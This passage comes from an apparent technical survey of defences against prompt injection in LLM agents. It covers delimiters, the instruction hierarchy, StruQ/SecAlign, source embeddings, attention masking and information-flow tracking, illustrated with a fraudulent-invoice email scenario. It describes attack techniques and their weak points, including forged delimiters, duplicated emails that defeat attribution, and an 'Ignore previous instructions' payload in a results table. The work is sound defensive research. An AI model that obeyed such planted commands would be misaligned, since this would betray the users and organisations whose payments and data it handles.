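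Mogford first pushed the activations along the probe's "reasoning" direction, which changed the probe's score but hardly affected attack success. Pushing along a second direction, derived from the difference between attacks that had worked and attacks that had failed, also had little effect, so the method was probably too weak to show whether the "reasoning" direction mattered. Mogford then replaced the activations of successful attack text with those of a reworded version that usually failed. Success fell from 75% to 25%, but random changes of the same size reduced it just as much. The experiment used only 16 harmful requests, and Mogford does not claim to have settled the question. Two other findings count somewhat against the probe. About 95% of the difference between the two versions of the text lay outside the directions that the probe uses, and the probe's score no longer predicted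 success among attacks written in the same style.

One of the paper's authors replied that the probe only measures role confusion, and that the paper never claimed the probe's direction was the cause. The author's argument rests on the 1,000 attempts, where the command never changed. If some hidden factor, rather than role confusion, explained why high-scoring commands succeed, it would have to respond to role marks when the words are the same, respond to wording that suggests a role, and make the model more likely to comply. The author says that anything that did all of that would be the role or part of it.

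This argument is reasonable, but "part of it" is broad. User marks indicate both that a person wrote the text and that it needs a response. Wording that makes a command seem to need a response could raise both the score and the success rate even while the model correctly identifies the command as coming from a web page. Tracking the source of text more accurately wouldn't help such a model, because its mistake would be about which sources have the authority to give commands.

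Other experiments give more reason not to assume that a model acts on a signal just because it is readable. Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Readable Before Actionable*, trained probes to tell whether a command was an instruction to carry out or just data. For example, the same sum might appear as a request to calculate it or inside a note that the user wanted summarised. On Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-7B, the probe scored a randomly chosen instruction higher than a randomly chosen piece of data 92% of the time, even when quotation marks accompanied one role in training and the other in testing.

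The researchers then took pairs of requests, one for a weather tool and one for a calculator, and copied the activations' component along the probe-related "role" direction from one request to the other. At layers 8 to 16, this never changed which tool the model chose, although the role was already readable there. At layers 18 to 22, it changed the choice in 82–98% of cases. Both requests in each pair were genuine instructions, so the direction must carry information about more than role at those later layers. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that the test did not isolate role.

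A model can also respond to the source of a text without being able to report it. *From Simulation to Enaction* (Asvin G. and Lindsey, 2026) found that chat models are much less uncertain about the next word when continuing their own text than when continuing another model's, partly because they track how surprising each incoming word is. When asked whether someone else had started its answer, Llama 3.1 used a separate mechanism that compared the answer with what it had planned to talk about. A model could therefore fail the word-pair test and still process its own words differently from the user's.

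Models may have no single "who is speaking" signal, so a five-way probe could miss much of how they track speakers. *Slot Machines* (2026) reports that models separate what the user mentioned from what the assistant mentioned, but relative to the current speaker, with no fixed place for each. *Who is In Charge?* (2025) found that conflicts between system and user instructions appeared along a different direction from conflicts involving social authority. *Many Are My Names* (Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) found that a model playing a persona keeps a core of features associated with the assistant, while the characters in its stories lack them.

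### Can role marks still govern behaviour?

Role marks do affect some models' behaviour when the text's style doesn't conflict with them. *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?* (Li, Li et al., 2026) compared the activations of 25 open models when the same neutral descriptions appeared in an assistant, user or system message. In 13 models, the activations for text in the assistant's message were distinct from those for the same text in the other two roles. Seven of those 13 could also identify their own messages. Qwen3.8-27B, for example, gave the answer "you" a probability of 0.77 for assistant messages and at most 0.07 for the others. None of the 12 models without the difference in activations could identify their own messages.

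Li and colleagues then edited that difference, with more success than Mogford had. At each layer they found the eight directions along which the assistant and user versions of a text differed most, and replaced the assistant version's values along those directions with the user version's. In all six models they edited, the rate of "you" answers fell to 7% or less. The reverse edit made the models claim user messages as their own, although the effect was slight in some. The models could still multiply and report the last number in the message, so the edits hadn't simply damaged them.

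The edits also changed behaviour when nobody asked about sources. In a guessing game, the writer of one message said they had chosen a secret number. The model should wait for a guess if it wrote that message, and make a guess if the user wrote it. Several models played correctly, and where the edits changed a model's role, they did so in the direction the researchers had predicted.

Models can rely on surprisingly incidental details to tell who wrote a message. Qwen3.8-27B's software normally puts an empty reasoning block in the model's earlier messages. When researchers removed the block and had the model answer without reasoning, the probability that it recognised its own messages fell from 0.79 to 0.10, even though the word "assistant" was still there.

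The study did not test the case that matters most for prompt injection. Its texts had no distinctive style, contained no instructions and did not arrive as tool results. Ye and colleagues also tested two of its models, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b. Both models can recognise their own messages from the marks when the text is neutral, but in both, text written in a user's style registers mostly as user text even inside tool marks. So style can override a model's working internal record of who wrote what.

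The difference between models seems to come from training. Qwen3.5-27B and Qwen3.6-27B have the same architecture as Qwen3.8-27B, but neither sets its own messages apart. Li and colleagues suspect that models learn to do so when they are trained as agents, because an agent does its job better if it can tell its own records from the rest of its input. They suggest testing this by comparing a model before and after such training.

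## Marking the source of text in a model's input and training

A model may learn about sources as a side effect of being trained as an agent, but developers have also tried to teach it about them directly. Their methods range from putting extra punctuation around an email to changing the calculations the model performs on every word of it.

### Marks in the text

The simplest method requires no change to the model. The developer's software puts an unusual string of characters, called a delimiter, before and after any untrusted text, and the system prompt includes an instruction not to obey anything between the delimiters. In 2024 Hines and colleagues proposed a family of such methods called spotlighting, some of which also alter the text. For example, the software can replace every space in an email with a rare symbol, or convert the whole email into a code such as Base64, so that every part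 looks different from anything the user typed.

Marks of this kind help against some attacks but not others. *Origin Is All You Need* (Zhang, Huang and Gu, 2026) compared several defences on Meta's Llama-3-8B. Delimiters cut the attack success rate from 32.5% to 11.7% on one set of attacks, but only from 24.1% to 22.4% on another. Enclosing untrusted text in a random sequence, which an attacker can't guess in advance, lowered the success rate on three sets but raised it from 17.2% to 26.6% on the fourth, which hid commands in maths problems.

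*Instructional Segment Embedding* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) points out two weaknesses of delimiters. Only a few tokens carry information about the source, so the delimiter's influence may fade over a long document. An attacker who discovers the delimiter can forge it. Software can delete forged copies before the text reaches the model, but the model still has to keep track of which words lie between the real ones. As Ye and colleagues found with role marks, the style of the text can easily influence the model more than a mark around it.

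### Ranking the sources

Developers can instead train a model to act on the marks. In 2024 Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI introduced the instruction hierarchy, in which they ranked the sources of instructions and trained a model to follow the higher-ranked source when two conflict. Their ranking put the system message first, then the user, then tool results. OpenAI later added a level for developers between the system and the user, and its current *Model Spec* keeps essentially this ranking.

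Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, a later OpenAI paper, express the rule mathematically. Let B₀ be the set of all possible replies, and let Cᵢ be the replies that would satisfy the instructions of source i, counting down from the highest-ranked source. Then

Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if that set contains any replies, and Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ if it doesn't.

Suppose the system message forbids revealing the PIN 1234, and the user asks for it. This rules out every reply that contains the PIN. No other reply would satisfy the user, so the model follows the system message instead of the user's request.

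The rule settles conflicts between instructions, but a planted instruction doesn't have to conflict with any other. Suppose the fraudulent email also asked the invoice agent to send a copy of the payment confirmation to a new address. The agent could do that and still pay the invoice as its user asked, so under the rule alone it should comply. The *Model Spec* covers this case separately by giving tool text no authority unless a higher-ranked party grants it.

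Guo and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-5-Mini to follow the ranking. Each training task had a simple high-ranked instruction, such as "reply in valid JSON", a blank space for a lower-ranked message, and a short program that checked whether the reply obeyed the high-ranked instruction. The researchers kept the tasks easy so that a failure would reflect confusion about rank and not a lack of ability. A second model, which had no safety guardrails, filled in the blank by writing a message, testing it on GPT-5-Mini and revising it based on the result. GPT-5-Mini received a reward whenever its reply passed the check. As GPT-5-Mini improved, the second model had to find messages that were harder to resist.

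A model could score well on such tasks by refusing anything that mentions a password. To prevent this, the researchers included requests that only looked forbidden, such as one for a password that the system message said was not confidential, and counted refusing them as a failure. When they left these tasks out, the model's helpfulness score on safety tests fell from 77% to 61%.

With all the tasks included, the share of conflicts that the model handled correctly rose from 84.1% to 94.1%, averaged over 16 tests. On an internal OpenAI test of planted commands, such as commands to send malicious emails, it rose from 44% to 100%, but on a public test only from 88% to 91%. The researchers also paid 127 people to attack the models, with a bounty for each success. They succeeded against the original model on 36.2% of tasks and against the trained one on 11.7%. The trained model did slightly worse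 in ordinary conversation, where judges preferred its answers to those of an older OpenAI model 66% of the time, down from 71% before the training.

Guo and colleagues then froze the improved model and trained another model to attack it. The attacker rarely succeeded at first, but it succeeded more often as it trained. In adaptive tests, attackers who can adjust to a trained defence have generally got past it much more often than a fixed set of attacks would suggest.

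Other researchers have found gaps in the ranking. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) extends it beyond four levels, which an agent with many kinds of source may need. The paper also cites evidence that a message can override the ranking in deployed models by claiming authority, such as expertise in a subject. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) shows that the software around a model sometimes moves outside text to a higher level automatically, so a model can follow the ranking perfectly and still obey an attacker.

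### Two channels, and the danger of learning patterns

Another training approach uses just two channels, one for instructions and one for data. StruQ, published by Chen and colleagues in 2024, separates the channels with special tokens and removes those tokens from the data so that an attacker can't forge them. It trains the model on examples in which the data contains a stray instruction and the correct answer ignores it. SecAlign, a later method from some of the same researchers, shows the model two answers to each such example and trains it to prefer the one that does what the user asked over the one that obeys the stray instruction.

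Both methods do well on standard tests, but a good score doesn't show that the model has learned to rely on the channel. In the training examples, every planted instruction is in the data channel, and most also share other features, such as wording or position. A model can therefore score equally well in training by ignoring anything that resembles a known attack or by ignoring every instruction in the data channel, so it may learn either rule.

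Wu and colleagues found signs of this when they recreated StruQ's training on Llama-2-13B. Their attacks tried to make the model print the word "hacked". When the planted text came at the end of the data, as it did in training, the trained model resisted 99% of attacks on average, against 51% for a model that had the same delimiters but had never trained on attacks. The researchers then put the planted text at both the beginning and the end of the data, with these results:

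| Type of planted text | Resisted without attack training | Resisted with attack training |
|---|---|---|
| A bare command | 66% | 68% |
| A command set off by special characters | 72% | 76% |
| "Ignore previous instructions" and a command | 52% | 96% |
| A fake answer to the user, then a new command | 13% | 91% |

Attack training now gave almost no protection against the two plainest attacks, but it still worked well against the two with distinctive content. The model may have learned to recognise suspicious phrases and fake answers wherever they appeared, but to ignore bare commands only when they came at the end of the data. A model that had learned not to obey the data channel would have resisted all four attacks.

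Zhang and colleagues provide even clearer evidence that a model can get an excellent score without using information about where text came from. As a control for their own method, they trained models to ignore planted commands without marking those commands, so the models had only the text itself to use. One of these models, a version of Mistral-7B, obeyed just 0.34% of planted commands of the kind it had trained on, but 17.77% of those in an unfamiliar set of attacks.

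The best way to test whether a model has learned to use source labels or only to recognise attack patterns is to keep the text the same and change its label. The model should obey "print the word hacked" when it comes from the user but not when it comes from an email. A model that has only learned attack patterns will treat the two alike. The test should also include ordinary-looking commands in the data, which such a model will tend to obey, and suspicious-looking commands from the user, which it will tend to refuse.

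The SEP benchmark comes close to this. It contains 9,160 pairs of a task and data to perform it on. The experimenter adds an unrelated instruction to the task in one version and to the data in another. A model scores high if it carries out the instruction only when the instruction is part of the task.

### Putting the label into every token

A language model first looks up each token in a table to get a list of numbers, called its embedding. The word "pay" gets the same numbers whether the user or an attacker typed it, so the model has to infer the source from the surrounding text.

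Wu and colleagues changed this step by adding a second table with one list of numbers for each type of source. If token m is the word xₘ and comes from a source of type hₘ, the model starts from

eₘ = E_token[xₘ] + E_segment[hₘ],

where h is 0 for the system, 1 for the user, 2 for outside data and 3 for the model's own output. The model learns the four new lists during fine-tuning. Every token now carries its source label, however long the document is. An attacker can't forge the label by typing something, because the software supplies h separately from the text.

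These segment embeddings helped most when the model had not been trained on attacks. Average resistance to attacks at the end of the data rose from 51% with delimiters alone to 66%, and resistance to the fake-answer attack rose from 7% to 40%. The embeddings also reduced a weakness that remained after attack training. In the experiment with moved attacks, they raised the trained model's resistance to a bare command from 68% to 76%. The model's general ability hardly changed. Wu and colleagues tested only single exchanges, on models with 8 or 13 billion parameters, and acknowledge that the method gives limited protection against attackers who adapt to it.

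*ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) tested segment embeddings on six models and found much less benefit. Planted commands succeeded about as often, on average, as they did in a model that had delimiters and a prompt explaining them. The numbers representing the text inside the model were easy to tell apart by source in the first layer, but by the later layers the distinction was about as blurred as in the ordinary model.

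Their own method rotates the embeddings of data instead of adding something to them. An instruction token keeps its usual embedding E[x], while the same token in the data gets R·E[x]. The rotation R takes the numbers in pairs and turns each pair through 90 degrees:

(a, b) → (−b, a).

The two versions of a word are always at right angles to each other, since a·(−b) + b·a = 0, so from the start the model can tell them apart. Every data token goes through the same rotation, so the distances and angles between data tokens stay the same, and the model can reuse much of what it has already learned about how words relate. The rotation is fixed and adds no parameters to train, but the model still needs fine-tuning to adapt to it.

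Zverev and colleagues fine-tuned the models on about 52,000 ordinary examples with no attacks in them, so the models had no attack patterns to memorise. ASIDE still raised their SEP scores by 12 to 44 percentage points over the same models with delimiters. On a test with commands planted in ordinary documents, the average attack success rate fell from 14.7% to 4.9%. On a harder test, with attacks modelled on StruQ's, it fell from 45% to 36%, but nearly all of the improvement came from two of the six models, Qwen3-8B and Mistral-7B. The other four changed little, and one of them got slightly worse.

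In the most useful experiment, the researchers changed the label and kept the words the same. They took 1,000 examples with a command planted in the data and gave the command's tokens the unrotated embeddings that instructions normally get. The model, a version of Llama 3.1, obeyed the command almost twice as often. This is direct evidence that the label itself affects what the model does, but it also means that the correct label prevented only about half of the failures seen with the wrong one.

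ASIDE has only two labels, and Zverev and colleagues tested it only on single exchanges. An agent's input also includes its own reasoning and earlier tool calls, which don't fit neatly under either label. Both the ledger and the fraudulent email would count as data, so the rotation could help the invoice agent ignore the email's commands but wouldn't help it decide which account number to believe.

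### Limiting attention by source

Zhang and colleagues go further and restrict how much the model can draw on text from an untrusted source. Their provenance-aware transformer gives each token one of four labels, called rings. Ring 0 is for the operator's instructions, Ring 1 for the model's own output, Ring 2 for the user and other trusted content, and Ring 3 for untrusted outside text. In their threat model, the attacker can write anything in an outside source but can't change the system prompt, the model's weights or the software that assigns the rings. In the strictest tests, the attacker can also inspect the whole model and design attacks against it.

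The ring enters the model in two places. It changes the embedding in much the same way as Wu and colleagues' method:

xᵢ = E_token[tᵢ] + α · E_ring[rᵢ],

where tᵢ is the token, rᵢ is its ring, and α is a number that the model learns, to keep later steps from drowning out the label. The ring also changes attention, the process by which a model decides how much each token should draw on the tokens before it. For token i and an earlier token j, the model computes the score

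aᵢⱼ = (qᵢ · kⱼ) / √d + B[rᵢ, rⱼ].

Here qᵢ and kⱼ are lists of d numbers that the model computes from the two tokens, and in an ordinary model they would determine the whole score. The extra term B depends only on the rings. Before the second stage of training, the researchers set it to a large negative number, −δ, wherever the model's output or trusted text would draw on Ring 3, and to zero everywhere else. The model turns scores into weights by taking exponentials, so the extra term multiplies an untrusted token's weight by e^(−δ) before the weights are rescaled to add up to one. A δ of 10 would divide the weight by about 22,000 before rescaling. The restriction also applies to trusted text because a planted command could otherwise affect the answer indirectly, by influencing a trusted token.

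Training has two stages. The first uses 105,000 general examples to get the model used to the rings, and the second uses about 60,000 examples, 40% of which contain a planted command to ignore. The fairest comparison is with a model that went through the attack training without rings. These are the attack success rates on sets of attacks that neither version had seen:

| Model and attack set | Original model | Attack training, no rings | Attack training with rings |
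|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, PI-Attack | 21.30% | 2.32% | 0.03% |
| Llama-3-8B, DataSentinel | 24.14% | 8.62% | 0.00% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, PI-Attack | 34.83% | 3.74% | 0.00% |
| Mistral-7B, PI-Attack | 43.58% | 17.77% | 0.03% |

The rings also protected Llama-3-8B against attacks designed using the model's own weights. One such method succeeded 20% of the time without the rings and less than 2% of the time with them.

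Nearly all of the protection comes from the attention term. When Zhang and colleagues set it to zero in the finished Llama model and left the ring embeddings in place, attacks succeeded 68% to 90% of the time, much more often than against the original model. The embeddings gave little or no protection by themselves, possibly because the attention term was already hiding Ring 3 during training, so the model did not need to learn what the embeddings meant.

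This design's weakness is that the model can hardly read anything in Ring 3. The training examples label only the planted command as Ring 3 and put the harmless text around it in Ring 2. Real software cannot identify which sentence in an email is the attack, so it would have to put the whole email in one ring. If the invoice agent's emails go in Ring 3, the agent can't use a genuine invoice from a supplier or tell its user what the fraudulent email says. Putting them in Ring 2 instead would mean the rings don't protect the agent. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the model suppresses legitimate Ring 3 text too, and suggest using more rings, or weaker suppression combined with a detector for suspicious passages.

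Their test of usefulness wouldn't reveal this problem, because it consists of general requests rather than questions about untrusted documents. On that test, a judge preferred the Llama model with rings to the original 48.8% of the time, close to even. A near-zero attack success rate is much less impressive if the model achieves it by ignoring the text, and so far the method hasn't been tested on whether the model can resist attacks while still reading the text.

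### What the laboratories report

The companies with the strongest models publish results from their own prompt-injection tests. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports OpenAI's October figures for GPT-6 Sol, and TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* covers OpenAI's August figures for GPT-5.6 Sol. VentureBeat compiled the results Anthropic published in May for an agent that operates a web browser.

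| Model | Test | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | OpenAI's test of commands in outside content | 2.87% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI's tests of commands in content supplied through tools | 3.77% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic's browser test, no added safeguards | 31.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | The same test, with safeguards | 0.5% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | The same test, no added safeguards | 5.9% |

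These numbers don't show which company's models are safer, because the companies used different attacks and tasks. Anthropic has also released several models since then. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced the most recent, Claude Fable 5.2, in November. In June, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 had the lowest attack success rate of any model up to then on a benchmark from the security company Gray Swan.

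OpenAI's models do far better when the attack comes from the user. Users' attempts to override higher-ranked instructions succeeded 0.01% of the time against GPT-6 Sol and about 0.05% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol. Commands planted in outside content, the main danger for the invoice agent, succeeded hundreds of times as often against GPT-6 Sol and about 75 times as often against GPT-5.6 Sol.

A low success rate per attempt can also add up if the attacker keeps trying. In Guo and colleagues' experiment with paid attackers, only 0.4% of individual attempts on the improved model worked, but the attackers made an average of 52 attempts per task and broke the model on 11.7% of tasks. Someone who can send the invoice agent unlimited emails has the same advantage.

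## How source labels spread through an agent's reasoning

Role marks, ranked instructions and special embeddings all rely on the model to treat text differently depending on its source. The software around the model can also keep its own source labels, which work whether or not the model uses them. The software can record where each input came from because it fetched the input. But it also has to label whatever the model writes, such as a payment order that combines information from a ledger entry, a user's request and a stranger's email.

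### Combining labels

In 1976 Dorothy Denning proposed arranging security labels for ordinary programs in a lattice, an ordering in which any two labels have a least upper bound, called their join and written ⊔. Information may flow from label A to label B only if A ⊑ B in this ordering. For example, public ⊑ secret, so public data may go into a secret file but not the other way round. A document that draws on both gets their join, which is secret.

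Kenneth Biba applied similar reasoning to integrity in 1977. Trusted data may flow anywhere, but untrusted data must not flow into anything trusted, so trusted ⊑ untrusted, and a mixture of the two is untrusted. In one version of Biba's model, a program's own trust level drops to that of the least trustworthy thing it has read. Secrecy and integrity both follow the same rule:

ℓ(y) = ℓ(x₁) ⊔ ℓ(x₂) ⊔ … ⊔ ℓ(xₙ),

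where y is a result computed from the inputs x₁ to xₙ, and ℓ(x) is the label of x.

Labels can also name the sources, in which case the join of two labels is their union: {ledger} ⊔ {email} = {ledger, email}. The invoice agent's belief that the email and the ledger disagree gets this label. A label with only two levels carries less information. "Trusted" means that outsiders couldn't have influenced a belief, so the employee's mistaken date of 31 July is as trusted as the ledger's 30 June. Two levels may be enough to stop a planted instruction, but they can't help with factual sycophancy.

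In 1982 Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer defined noninterference, a property that labelling of this kind should guarantee. If someone changes the untrusted inputs in any way at all, the trusted outputs must stay the same. In symbols,

T(t, u) = T(t, u′),

where T is the trusted part of the output, t is the trusted input, and u and u′ are any two untrusted inputs. Language models choose their words partly at random, so Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*, require only that the probabilities of the trusted outputs stay the same. For the invoice agent, this means that strangers' emails could not make any payment with a trusted label more or less likely.

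### Copying and deciding

Information flows explicitly when a program copies or transforms a value. If the invoice agent runs "account = the number in the email", the number 9082 goes into the payment, along with the email's label. Information flows implicitly when a value determines what the program does next. For example, the agent might pay today if the email contains the word "urgent" and on 30 June otherwise. Whoever wrote the email then chooses the payment date, even though no part of the email is copied into it.

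Programs that track labels handle implicit flows with an extra label for the current point in the program. *SPA* (2026), a system that checks an agent's plan against security rules, computes this label as

pc′ = pc ⊔ ℓ(p),

where pc is the label before the branch and p is the condition the program tests. Every step inside the branch inherits pc′, so a payment date set there is untrusted if the condition came from an email.

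Implicit flows are easy to miss all the same, because a branch that the program skips can carry information too. Consider these four lines:

```
pay_today = yes
wait = yes
if the email says "urgent": wait = no
if wait: pay_today = no
```

A tracker that updates labels only when a line runs will get this wrong. If the email says "urgent", the third line changes "wait" to "no", and the tracker marks "wait" as untrusted. The program then skips the last line, so "pay_today" stays "yes" and keeps its trusted label. If the email doesn't say "urgent", neither variable gets an untrusted label, and the last line changes "pay_today" to "no". The answer depends on the email in both cases, but it is labelled "trusted". Computer scientists have known about this problem for decades, and Garby and colleagues found it in CaMeL, a recent agent defence that tracks labels through model-written code. A checker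 can avoid the mistake by examining both branches before the program runs.

Taint tracking applies these rules to real software. The tracker marks data from untrusted sources, such as web forms, and marks the result of any operation that has a marked input. It raises an alarm if marked data reaches a sensitive operation, such as a database command. Security researchers have used the technique to find web pages that would run an attacker's script and phone apps that leak private data. It works because code specifies what each operation uses. In "total = price + tax", the total depends only on the price and the tax.

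### One untrusted email

A language model has no such code to inspect. Štorek, Holzer and colleagues (2026) point out in *GIF* that any token in a model's input may influence any token it writes afterwards. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) calls tracking labels through language models an open problem, and concludes that for now developers can only assume that the output depends on the whole input. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025), which introduced the FIDES defence, does this by giving each response the join of the labels on all the messages and tool descriptions the model received. The paper acknowledges that this may be too cautious.

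The invoice example shows how quickly the cautious rule stops being informative:

| Event | Label |
|---|---|
| The employee asks the agent to pay the invoice | Trusted |
| The ledger returns the account ending in 4417 | Trusted |
| The model writes "The account ends in 4417" | Trusted |
| The mailbox search returns the fraudulent email | Untrusted |
| The model orders a payment to 4417 | Untrusted |
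| The model orders a payment to 9082 | Untrusted |
| The employee asks for a list of this month's invoices, and the model writes it | Untrusted |

The fifth and sixth rows show alternative payments, one correct and one a theft, with the same label, so a rule that blocks untrusted payments would stop both. The label also depends too much on the order of events. If the agent had paid before it searched the mailbox, the payment to 4417 would have been labelled trusted.

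A join can never make a label more trusted, so an untrusted context stays untrusted until someone clears it. Security researchers call this spread of restrictive labels "label creep". If a share p of an agent's reads is untrusted and the reads are independent, the chance that the context is still clean after n reads is (1 − p)ⁿ. If one read in five is untrusted, that chance is 51% after three reads, 11% after ten and 1% after twenty. Real reads aren't independent, and an agent that answers email will usually lose its clean context on the first read.

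The cautious rule, which assumes that every input affected the output, is more often right for a single call to a language model than for a long task. *Sightline* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined model calls in open-source programs, where a template combines several inputs into one prompt. Only 12–14% of the inputs had no visible effect on the output. Programmers rarely put text in a prompt for no reason, but an agent's context fills up with whatever it has read during the task, and any one step probably needs much less of it.

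### Measuring which inputs mattered

Researchers have tried to reduce label creep by working out which inputs a model actually used. Siddiqui, Gaonkar and colleagues (2024), in *Permissive Information-Flow Analysis for Large Language Models*, do this by removing documents. The model first answers the question x using all the documents, C, and gives the answer y. The software then removes every document below a chosen trust level, which leaves C_L, and measures how well the model would still have predicted the same answer. It accepts the better label if

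U(y | x, C) − U(y | x, C_L) ≤ λ,

where U is a score for how well the model predicts y, and λ is the largest drop the developer will tolerate.

If the invoice agent has decided to pay 4417, removing the email barely changes the probability of that answer, because the ledger is enough to predict it. If the agent has decided to pay 9082, removing the email makes that answer very unlikely, so it stays untrusted. The method can therefore distinguish two payments that the cautious rule treats alike.

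The test misses some labels it could improve and makes others too generous. Siddiqui and colleagues tried it on 3,465 questions about pairs of news articles, one trusted and one not. A better label was possible for 647 questions, and the method found it for 57% of these with the 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2. But about 23% of the labels it improved were too generous, because the answer had needed the untrusted article. On a small set of agent conversations, it improved 17 of the 20 labels it should have, while asking the same model which documents it had used improved only 9.

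Before giving an answer a trusted label, the software discards the original answer and has the model write a new one from the trusted documents alone, because keeping the original would be dangerous if the label were wrong. If the method wrongly decides that the email didn't matter to the payment to 9082, the model has to choose an account again without seeing the email. An attacker can still add distracting text to prevent an answer from getting a trusted label, but can't insert text into an answer that has one. After a mistake like this, the new answer may be worse than the original. In the agent conversations where the untrusted document was necessary, leaving it out reduced the overlap with the correct answer by about 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1.

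Štorek and colleagues estimate a passage's influence by making small changes to the numbers that represent it inside the model and calculating how much the probabilities of the next word change. The method gives an estimate of the information flow in bits without removing any text. In one example, a hiring agent reads a CV containing a planted instruction to recommend the candidate at a salary of $200,000. The instruction contributes 82 bits to the recommendation, the employer's criteria 27 and the remaining text 16. A developer could block a decision when most of the influence comes from the applicant.

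This measure has a blind spot when the model is confident. Xu and colleagues proved that a closely related measure of sensitivity can be no larger than

√2 · (1 − p) · J,

where p is the probability the model gave to the word it wrote, and J is how strongly the passage affects the model's raw scores for each possible word. At p = 0.999, the factor in front of J is about 0.0014. An agent that has read the fraudulent email and is almost certain it should pay 9082 may therefore barely react to small changes in the email, even though it would have paid a different account if the email had never arrived.

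Removing one passage at a time, a common shortcut, has a different weakness. If the same content appears twice, removing either copy changes nothing, so neither seems to matter. In one experiment, Xu and colleagues added two extra copies of a passage that the model had used. Before they added the copies, single removal ranked that passage above an irrelevant one 93–97% of the time, depending on the model. Afterwards, the rate fell to 54–69%, where guessing would score 50%. An attacker could exploit this by sending the same email three times. Siddiqui and colleagues' method avoids the problem because it removes all the untrusted documents together.

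Their own tool, *Sightline*, uses attention. They proved that, for small changes, one passage can affect later text only if the model attends to it. But a model can attend to a passage without using it, and a passage it hardly attends to can still determine the answer. *Sightline* therefore learns from labelled examples which patterns of attention mean that the model used an input, and its threshold is then set to miss only a chosen share of the real flows. With that share set at 1%, it removed 44–66% of the unnecessary labels on previously unseen programs.

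*Sightline* also halved label creep in an agent based on Qwen3-8B. Under a rule that blocked consequential actions with untrusted labels, none of 34 attack actions got through. That is encouraging, but the sample is small, and a tracker that let 5% of attacks through would still have about a one-in-six chance of stopping all 34.

The 1% figure is also an average over ordinary programs, and it holds only if new cases resemble the ones used to set the threshold. Attackers have an incentive to look for cases that don't. Even without an attacker, misses add up over a long task. If a label must pass through ten steps, each with an independent 1% chance of losing it, it will disappear about 10% of the time.

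### Reconstructing the path afterwards

An auditor who has the complete log of an agent's run can use evidence that wasn't available while the agent was working. *Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Tang et al., 2026) presents NeuroTaint, which searches such logs for paths from untrusted sources to sensitive actions. It records each tool call in a graph and saves labels with stored memories so that it can follow a path into a later session.

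When the agent takes a sensitive action, NeuroTaint first checks for copying by looking for a unique code that it attached to the source text, then for shared wording, then for similar meaning, both in the whole document and in each short section. If it finds nothing, it looks for an implicit flow by asking a language model whether the agent would have taken the same action with a neutral text in place of the source. The result depends on that model's prediction, since NeuroTaint doesn't run the agent again. NeuroTaint also replaces sources one at a time, so duplicate emails could probably cause it to miss their influence.

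Cai and colleagues tested NeuroTaint on 400 scenarios, half of which contained a real flow. It found 187 of the 200 real flows and raised 16 false alarms, for a precision of 0.921, a recall of 0.935 and an F1 score of 0.928. Paraphrasing or a delay in memory had made ten of the 13 missed flows faint, and the other three were implicit.

The false alarms are more worrying for the invoice agent than one would expect from their number. Fourteen of the scenarios were deliberately built so that the agent's action had the same topic as the untrusted text but didn't come from it, and NeuroTaint flagged all fourteen. A correct payment to 4417 has the same supplier, invoice and amount as the fraudulent email, so NeuroTaint might well trace it to the email by mistake.

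The benchmark probably also makes NeuroTaint look better than it is. Cai and colleagues built the benchmark themselves, and its categories of real flow match the kinds of evidence that NeuroTaint looks for. Their comparison system, based on FIDES, had an F1 score of only 0.522, but 40 of its 92 misses came from four agent frameworks in which it flagged nothing. That looks more like a problem applying the system to those frameworks than a weakness in cautious labelling, which should catch almost everything within a session.

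### Declaring the path in advance

If an agent has to state which data each step will use, the software doesn't have to infer it. In *SPA*, for example, an agent might plan to look up the supplier's account number in the ledger, store it as A, and pay the invoice to A. The software passes the number between steps without the model rewriting it, so A depends only on the ledger, keeps its trusted label, and can't be affected by an email in the mailbox. This works well when the agent knows what to do before it reads anything untrusted. If it has to read the email to decide on the next step, the email's label spreads to that step.

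Garby and colleagues make it safer for an agent to read untrusted text by separating conversations. In their programming language for agents, a "fork" command makes a temporary copy of the conversation, in which the model can read an email and extract a number. The program then discards the copy and keeps the number, with its untrusted label. The main conversation never contained the email, so it stays trusted unless the program sends it the number. They proved that every program in their language satisfies their version of noninterference, including programs that run code written by the model.

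Other systems let the agent act freely and ask it to justify each action. *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (She, Liang and Kang, 2026) describes a checker that looks in the user's request and earlier results for evidence supporting each proposed tool call, including the choice of tool and every value passed to it. The checker is meant to catch honest mistakes, such as sending someone $30 when the user wanted to request $30 from them. On one benchmark, 2.1% of mistaken actions got past the checker, compared with 44.3% when a language model was simply asked to judge each action. On another, the improvement was smaller, from 32.4% to 18.7%.

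A link to evidence protects the agent only if the check also considers who supplied the evidence. The account number 9082, for example, has a valid link to an earlier result, but that result is the fraudulent email.

### When a belief can earn more trust

Under the join rule, an inferred belief can never be more trusted than its least trusted input. An agent can sometimes avoid this limit by reaching the same belief without that input. If an email and the ledger both give the account as 4417, the agent can base its belief on the ledger alone. If an email says that the invoice comes to £1,240, the agent can add up the amounts in the ledger and rely on its own total, even if the email prompted the calculation.

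Agreement between untrusted sources is harder to represent in a lattice. If two independent witnesses are each right 80% of the time and agree on a yes-or-no question whose answers seemed equally likely beforehand, their shared answer has a 94% chance of being right. But the join of two untrusted labels is still "untrusted", because the label records who could have influenced the belief, not how likely it is to be true. This is safer for the invoice agent, because anyone who can send it one fraudulent email can send another that supports the first.

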